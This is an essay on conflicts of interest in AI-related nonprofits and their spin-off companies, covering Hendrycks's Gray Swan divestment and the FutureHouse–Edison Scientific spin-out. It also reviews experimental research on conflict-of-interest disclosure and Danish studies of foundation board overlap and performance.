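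The complaint was about which law a nonprofit should support, not a deal between CAIS and Gray Swan, so the laws on related-party transactions didn't help. Recusal would have been awkward. The Action Fund reported two voting directors, one of them independent. Its return names only Hendrycks and two paid employees, and the tax form doesn't count paid employees as independent, so the independent director was apparently Hendrycks. If he had withdrawn from decisions about SB 1047, a single employee of the fund would have made them.

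### What Hendrycks gave up

Gray Swan (2024) said that Hendrycks was giving up his "entire financial stake" to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and that he would stay on as an unpaid adviser without shares. The company took no position on SB 1047 and said it wouldn't design its products to meet the bill's audit requirements.

It is unclear from the statement whether Hendrycks sold the shares, gave them away or returned them to the company, or at what price. These details matter because a founder who sells shares to a colleague for part of any future profit, or who keeps a right to buy them back, still has a financial interest. There is no indication that Hendrycks did either.

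Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan was probably worth a modest sum when he gave it up. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* praised him for giving away about $20 million in shares, but a footnote corrects this, saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less and that the $20 million was stock in Elon Musk's xAI, which Hendrycks says he turned down. The governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill that prompted the divestment, in September 2024. Gray Swan has since raised $40 million from investors, according to Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, so the shares might have become valuable.

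Hendrycks has used the same approach elsewhere. He told TIME that he advised xAI for $1 a year and held no shares in it, to avoid conflicts of interest (TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*). In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models, and joked that this role paid 12 times as much, or $12 a year (Goldman's *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, 2024). He was still advising xAI in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025).

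These arrangements remove the financial interest but leave the relationship with the company in place. An adviser may hesitate to criticise a company that could stop listening to him, and a co-founder's reputation rises with his company's. If CAIS published a comparison of AI models that included xAI's, Hendrycks would have a reason to leave the scoring to colleagues even though he owned no shares.

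Hendrycks's divestment did not remove the conflict of another Gray Swan founder, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Kolter founded the company with Hendrycks and Matt Fredrikson. Gray Swan advertises itself as trusted by "every major frontier lab", which presumably includes OpenAI. If so, Kolter has a business tie that is missing from Not For Private Gain's list of OpenAI directors' interests. He could easily recuse himself from talks about Gray Swan's contracts with OpenAI, but not from decisions about how much testing a model needs, because that is the committee's work.

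### FutureHouse and Edison Scientific

Sam Rodriques and Andrew White started FutureHouse in 2023 to build an "AI scientist", software that can search the literature, form hypotheses and analyse data. Its main donor is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In *Announcing Edison Scientific* (2025), Rodriques and White explained that demand had outgrown the nonprofit. Executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had shown interest in its AI agents. The founders didn't think donations should fund billing systems and customer support when investors would pay for them.

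That is a sound reason to form a company, but it doesn't determine what the company should pay for the nonprofit's work. The two organisations have said very little about that.

| Question | What FutureHouse and Edison have said |
|---|---|
| Who leads them? | Rodriques is director and chief executive of both. White is Edison's chief technology officer, and in 2025 he was also helping to run FutureHouse |
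| Which staff moved? | "A portion of the team" |
| What technology moved? | The platform through which scientists use FutureHouse's agents |
| Did Edison buy or license it, and on what terms? | Not announced |
| Does FutureHouse own shares in Edison? | Not announced |
| How many shares do the founders own? | Not announced |
| Who approved the terms for FutureHouse? | Not announced |

The move may have involved more than "a portion of the team." SiliconANGLE's *Edison Scientific raises $70M to build autonomous AI scientists for research* (2025) reported that Edison's purpose was to take over the core AI research developed at FutureHouse. Edison's website now lists the four best-paid people on FutureHouse's 2024 tax return, including both founders.

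FutureHouse's literature agent, PaperQA, raises no conflict because FutureHouse had released it as open-source software, which Edison's competitors can use too. The conflict concerns what only Edison received, such as the platform and any software that FutureHouse hadn't released.

### Who could have approved the deal

According to its return on Siviq, the California nonprofit FutureHouse had four directors at the end of 2024: Rodriques, Tom Kalil, Adam Marblestone and Tony Kulesa. The return lists three of them as independent, evidently all but Rodriques. Each of the three spent about 15 minutes a week on FutureHouse.

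Kulesa is a partner at Pillar VC, an investment firm that backed Edison Scientific at its founding (Rodriques and White, 2025, *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science*). Edison now lists him among its leaders as "Executive Director" and calls him a founding board member of FutureHouse, without saying whether he is still on that board. He could have been independent in 2024, before Edison existed, and still have had an interest in Edison's deal with FutureHouse a year later.

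If Rodriques owned shares in Edison and the other seats hadn't changed, his position could have decided whether the board could act, because California requires the votes of a majority of all directors in office.

- If Kulesa was still a director and had an interest through Pillar, the board needed three votes and had only two.
- If he had left and nobody had replaced him, the board needed two votes, so Kalil and Marblestone both had to agree.

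In the first case, FutureHouse would have needed to get approval from the attorney general or a court, or to appoint a new director. It may have taken one of these steps, or Kulesa may have resigned in time. The public can't tell, because neither organisation has said who was on the board or who voted.

A fair price would also have been hard to set. FutureHouse spent about $12 million in 2023 and 2024 combined, but it reported only $28,111 in intangible assets at the end of 2024. Accounting rules generally treat research as an expense, so software that a lab writes itself may hardly appear on its balance sheet. Edison raised $70 million six weeks after the spin-out.

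Suppose, for illustration, that the investors received 20% of Edison for that money. The company would have been worth $280 million before they invested. If FutureHouse had owned 10% then, its shares would have been worth $28 million, about three times what it spent in 2024. Part of Edison's value came from its staff and plans, so FutureHouse's fair share is debatable. But owning some shares could be worth more to the nonprofit than several years of donations.

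A disinterested board could also have made free access for academics a condition of the deal, so that Edison couldn't withdraw it when money ran short. FutureHouse hasn't said whether it did this. Rodriques and White said in November 2025 that Edison was committed to a generous free service for scientists. In December they offered academics and students 650 credits a month, for which other users pay $200, but said they couldn't promise to keep this up forever.

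New conflicts will keep arising. FutureHouse offers its research fellows access to Edison's technology as well as its own (FutureHouse), so someone must decide whether the nonprofit pays for Edison's. Rodriques also has to divide his time between the two organisations. A promising new method could go to either one, because almost any discovery would suit both FutureHouse's goal of speeding up basic science that improves health and Edison's goal of curing all diseases by mid-century.

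### When giving up the shares works

Divestment works better than recusal when the conflict affects a founder's everyday work. Hendrycks spoke, wrote and testified about SB 1047. Proper recusal would have required him to leave the campaign, and the bill would have lost one of its best-informed supporters. Giving up his shares let him continue without a financial interest in the result.

Giving up shares can also make a person more believable. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 over the dangers of AI, two months before he would have received his shares. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His warnings could still be wrong, but nobody can attribute them to a financial interest in those shares.

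Giving up shares costs some founders more than others. Gray Swan was a side project for Hendrycks, whose main job was at CAIS. The nonprofit paid its executive director about $321,000, according to LucidoData's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. Edison is a main business for Rodriques and White, and their shares could be worth far more than their salaries. Investors also usually want founders to hold shares, because ownership gives them more reason to stay and make the company succeed. If Rodriques and White had sold theirs at the start, Edison might have found it harder to raise $70 million.

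Recusal doesn't suit FutureHouse and Edison well either, because choosing which research to pursue is part of Rodriques's job at both. It would be better for him to give up one of the jobs. The founders said in 2025 that they would run both organisations only "for the time being", which suggests they saw the problem. A new chief executive of FutureHouse with no shares in Edison could bargain with Rodriques, although one he had chosen might be reluctant to press him.

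### What a small nonprofit could publish

Small nonprofits can't afford OpenAI's lawyers or a nine-person board, but they can publish a page or two about a deal with a founder's company:

- **The licence terms.** What the company may use, whether others may use it too, how long the licence lasts, what the nonprofit receives in cash or shares, and how it can end the licence.
- **The valuation.** Who valued the technology, when and by what method, and what range they arrived at.
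- **The people who approved it.** The names of the directors who voted and any ties they have to the company or its investors.
- **The recusals.** Who withdrew, and whether they stayed out of the negotiations and the discussion or only the vote.

After a divestment, the founder could add the date, who received the shares, and whether there is any way to get them back.

If a company doesn't want customers or competitors to see its royalty rate, the nonprofit could publish a range or wait a year before giving the figure. It has less excuse for withholding the names of the directors who voted, since these are of little use to a competitor.

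FutureHouse's conflict-of-interest policy and 2025 tax return should be available on request. FutureHouse reported in its 2024 return that it makes the policy available to the public. The policy requires the board to approve and oversee a plan for each reported conflict. The 2025 return covers the year of the spin-out and was due by mid-November 2026, even with the usual extension. It may have to list business deals with Edison and their amounts.

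## Studies of disclosure and of separate boards

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In the best-known experiment, advisers who profited from high estimates exaggerated about twice as much when the people they advised had been told about this incentive. Research on separate boards is more encouraging. Danish companies owned by foundations earned more than twice as much on their assets when the company and foundation boards shared only one or two people as when the boards were identical. But that research measured profit, and most of the founders were dead, so they had no conflict of interest to manage. None of these studies covered AI organisations.

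### Coins in a jar

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on disclosure with 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others were advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

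Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. The researchers also paid one group of advisers for accurate guesses, so those advisers had no conflict of interest. The other two groups earned more if the estimator guessed too high. Estimators advised by one of these groups didn't know this, while those advised by the other saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid.

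Cain, whose doctoral dissertation has the same title, gives the results in full. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

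Advisers also wrote down their own estimates of what each jar was worth, and earned a bonus if they were right. Their suggestions exceeded these private estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by $7.10 when it was disclosed. The researchers had predicted this increase for two reasons. An adviser who expects the other person to discount the advice may exaggerate to make up for it. An adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

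With the warning, estimators departed from the advice by about $2.50 more (not a statistically significant difference), but the advice itself rose by $4. Their errors grew, and they earned about a fifth less, though the drop in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

The experiment was flawed because nearly everyone undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were further off than without it.

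The same researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses near the campus. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, so a dishonest adviser risked losing the estimator's trust. Advisers also had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. This time disclosure led estimators to discount the advice significantly, which tended to bring their estimates closer to the actual prices. Even so, Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the first experiment.

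### From the laboratory to the boardroom

People find it hard to ignore a number even when they know they should. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the US population, after showing them an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students also read that the suggested answer came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggested answers strongly influenced the students' estimates, and the warnings made no significant difference.

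In the licence example, a founder who proposes a 4% royalty before leaving the room could influence the two outside directors in the same way, even if they know exactly what the founder stands to gain. An independent appraisal, obtained before the founder mentions any figure, would protect them better.

Disclosure can also create social pressure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe people who trusted advice less after learning of a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it. Once the conflict is disclosed, rejecting the advice openly denies the adviser a benefit. An outside director who has worked with a founder for years may feel this pressure more strongly than a student who has never met the adviser.

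Other experiments have found that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable results apply outside the laboratory. They argue that disclosure worked best in experiments where it was unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the argument applies well to founders, because a founder who wants a cheap licence usually believes it would be good for the mission.

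People with a conflict may also underrate it. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a later paper on disclosure, cites research in which doctors considered gifts from drug companies less influential than patients did. Founders are therefore poor judges of which of their own interests are worth mentioning.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore wrote of their finding, "We do not believe that this is a general result" (quoted in Decision Science News, *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*). They later studied exaggeration and reduced guilt in more detail in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

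The main difference between the laboratory and a boardroom is that a board can do more with the information. The estimators had no other adviser and couldn't examine the jar themselves. A board that learns of a founder's interest can send the founder out of the room, hire an appraiser and ask other companies for offers. Disclosure makes those steps possible, but the experiments didn't test them. The experiments are more relevant when a founder discloses an interest and goes on giving advice, as Sam Altman did when he recommended Helion to OpenAI's board.

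A disclosure rule can also change what people do before they have anything to disclose. Cain found that people will avoid the conditions that trigger disclosure, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off. A founder could similarly keep a stake just below the 35% threshold in the federal tax rules.

### Danish foundations and their companies

Foundations control about a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. The foundations' directors usually choose their own successors, receive a fixed fee and rarely, if ever, own shares in the company. A regulator can replace them only for gross violations, which don't include running the company badly. On average, these companies are about as profitable as other Danish companies, although economists would normally expect them to do poorly.

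In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) looked for an explanation in each foundation's relationship with its company. They defined "managerial distance" as the degree to which a foundation has an identity separate from the company's. They expected directors at some distance from the company to act as "virtual owners", who judge its managers as a demanding outside owner would.

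A later version of the research, *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018), covers 110 companies between 2003 and 2008. In each, the foundation held more than half the votes. Hansmann and Thomsen gave a company one point for each of the following:

- No more than two people sit on both boards.
- Outside investors own some of the company, and its shares are not publicly traded.
- Some of the company's shares trade on the stock exchange.
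- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation's office has a different address from the company's.
- The foundation's charter includes a general charitable purpose.

A company can't get points for both the second and third items, so the highest possible score is five. Companies that scored zero earned 3.3% a year on their assets, and those that scored five earned 12.6%. After adjusting for year and for the company's size, age and industry, Hansmann and Thomsen found that each additional point was associated with a return 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average return was 5%.

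They also looked at overlap between the boards on its own.

| Foundation directors who were also directors or executives of the company | Share of the sample | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.5% |
| Up to 25% | 16% | 9.4% |
| Over 25%, up to 50% | 17% | 4.5% |
| Over 50%, up to 75% | 18% | 3.9% |
| Over 75%, but not all | 3% | 4.5% |
| All | 39% | 4.0% |

The average foundation had six directors, so an overlap of up to 25% usually meant one person, or two on a larger board. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest this small overlap keeps the foundation informed without letting the company's people dominate it. Their explanation is plausible, but only about eight companies had no overlap, so the evidence against complete separation is weak.

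In the table, companies with a 40% board overlap did hardly better than those with identical boards, so a foundation that adds one or two outsiders to a board full of company directors, as OpenAI's did, may gain little. Denmark now discourages foundations from filling most of their seats with company directors and requires those that do to explain why.

A foundation that is more separate from its company may find it easier to replace a weak chief executive. Hansmann and Thomsen found that each extra point on their index of separation was associated with about 1.6 times the odds that a company would change its chief executive in a given year. The association was stronger when profits were low. However, they couldn't tell dismissals from retirements.

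Companies whose foundation had at least one director with the founder's surname earned about 2.5 percentage points more, other things being equal, so founders' relatives did not seem to be a problem. This fits Eldar and Orberg's view that a nonprofit needs independence from investors more than from founders. But those relatives seldom had shares to protect, unlike the founders of most AI companies.

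Self-dealing also seems to be rare. Hansmann and Thomsen found very few known cases, perhaps because Danish foundations must report all deals involving a conflict to a government authority in audited accounts. Disclosure may be more useful here than in the coin experiment, because a director who expects an official to read about a deal may never propose it. But the known cases would also exclude any deals that directors managed to hide.

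### Does separation raise profits?

High profits might lead to separation rather than result from it. A profitable company can more easily pay for outside directors and a second office, and may also find it easier to list its shares.

Hansmann and Thomsen think this is only part of the explanation, because chance seems to have shaped many of the boards. Founders picked relatives and friends, and later directors left those arrangements in place. To test whether the index affected profits or profits affected the index, they calculated the index for 1998. It predicted profits in 2003 to 2008 about as well as the later index did, and companies with high profits in 1998 tended to have slightly lower scores afterwards. Both results are evidence against the idea that high profits led to high scores, though a single year's profit is an unreliable measure.

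Two other results are less favourable. When Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company with itself over time, the benefit of an extra point fell from 1.1 percentage points to 0.06, which is not statistically different from zero. Few companies changed their governance much in five years, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. Companies whose foundation had its own chief executive earned 2.8 percentage points less, although having one would seem to make a foundation more independent.

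Danish banks offer a rough comparison. After 1988, savings associations could become listed banks under the control of foundations, and the law required most of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board. Only 6 of the 17 that converted survived until 2009. Parliament dropped the requirement in 2011, after bank failures and the early results of this research became known. But the banks also differed from the industrial companies in that they had no admired founder whose work the directors wanted to preserve, and they had to get through a financial crisis.

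International evidence has similar limits. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, studied 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020 and matched those under foundation control with others of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-controlled companies performed at least as well as their matches. Schröder and Thomsen don't conclude that foundation ownership is better, because founders don't choose it at random and it rarely changes.

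They also found that foundation-owned companies were more profitable when their shares were not publicly traded. In the Danish sample, by contrast, companies with traded shares earned 10.6% and the others 4.2%. At least one item on the Danish index may therefore not work the same way elsewhere.

Schröder and Thomsen disclose funding from several foundations that own companies, including the Carlsberg, Lundbeck and Novo Nordisk foundations. Like the estimators who knew about the adviser's interest, their readers know about the funding but not how much to allow for it. The conclusions are modest, which is somewhat reassuring.

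### When profit is the wrong measure

Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, doubts that foundation-owned companies should be judged by profitability alone. How much this doubt matters depends on why the nonprofit owns the company.

If a nonprofit holds a company for income, profit is a fairly good measure of success, as long as the money reaches the charity. The Novo Nordisk Foundation refused to sell its drug company when the company was losing ground to competitors, and the company later took the risk of developing a treatment for diabetes and obesity. In 2023 the foundation received about $3.6 billion from the company and its other investments and made about $1.1 billion in grants. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, by contrast sold the last of its shares in its drug company in 1995 and spread the money over many investments. Both charities could judge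 their decision largely by the income it produced.

Profit can be a misleading measure of success when a nonprofit holds a company for a mission. Greyston Bakery, an American company that belongs to a foundation, hires people without interviews or background checks so that those with a criminal record or long gaps in employment can find work. Screening applicants might raise its profit but would defeat the purpose of the foundation's control. In the Danish study, the higher profit would have counted as an improvement, as would any profit an AI company gained by skipping safety tests to release a model sooner.

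Eldar and Orberg suggest that independent certifiers could check whether some missions are being carried out. For example, a certifier can count how many people with a criminal record a bakery employs. The responsible use of AI is harder to certify, so Eldar and Orberg would rely more on government supervision, which they admit is imperfect. To repeat the Danish study for AI safety, researchers would first need a measure of safety as clear as return on assets.

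A Danish foundation's directors can read their company's profit in its audited accounts and compare it with competitors' profits, without relying on the managers' explanations. An AI nonprofit's directors depend much more on the company's staff when they oversee safety, so the distance from the company that helps a board judge profits could leave it badly informed about safety.

The Danish results are therefore most useful for nonprofits that want money from a company, such as Mozilla's nonprofit parent when it sets royalties and dividends. The same would apply to FutureHouse if it held shares in Edison Scientific. They are much weaker evidence about whether a separate board at OpenAI or Anthropic would delay a dangerous model.

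Some mission-driven companies limit investors' power. Better Society Capital, a British company that funds charities and social enterprises, gives 80% of its votes to a nonprofit and caps the votes of commercial investors such as banks at 5%. It may pay out no more than half of its accumulated profits after tax. Eldar and Orberg recommend this kind of independence from investors, but these limits, like the rule for Newman's Own, would make it hard for an AI company to raise money.

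### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

According to Hansmann and Thomsen, researchers have not established that companies with more independent directors perform better. This may be partly because law and custom now push nearly all listed companies to have independent directors, which leaves few boards without them for comparison.

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) instead measures "co-option", the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. As co-option rose, the chief executive's job depended less on the company's performance, the chief executive's pay rose without becoming correspondingly more sensitive to results, and the company invested more. The share of directors who were both independent and already on the board when the chief executive took office explained the quality of the board's monitoring better than the usual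 count of independent directors did.

Directors appointed during a chief executive's tenure may feel loyal to that person. But the timing of their appointment isn't proof of loyalty, because successful chief executives stay longer and so more directors join during their tenure.

Co-opted directors have become more common in the United States since 2002, when Congress tightened the rules on company boards. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) summarizes research linking such directors to measures that protect companies from takeover. The link matters less for a company controlled by a nonprofit, because outsiders usually can't take it over.

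The broader finding about weak monitoring is more relevant to AI organisations. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors joined after Altman became chief executive, which would not count against any of them under the legal tests of independence.

The measure works less well when a founder has always run the company. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic from the start, so every director who joined later would count as co-opted, including those the Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed. Matt Mullenweg chose all four directors who joined Automattic's board in September 2026, and they would count the same way. For companies like these, the number of directors the founder helped choose would be a more useful measure.
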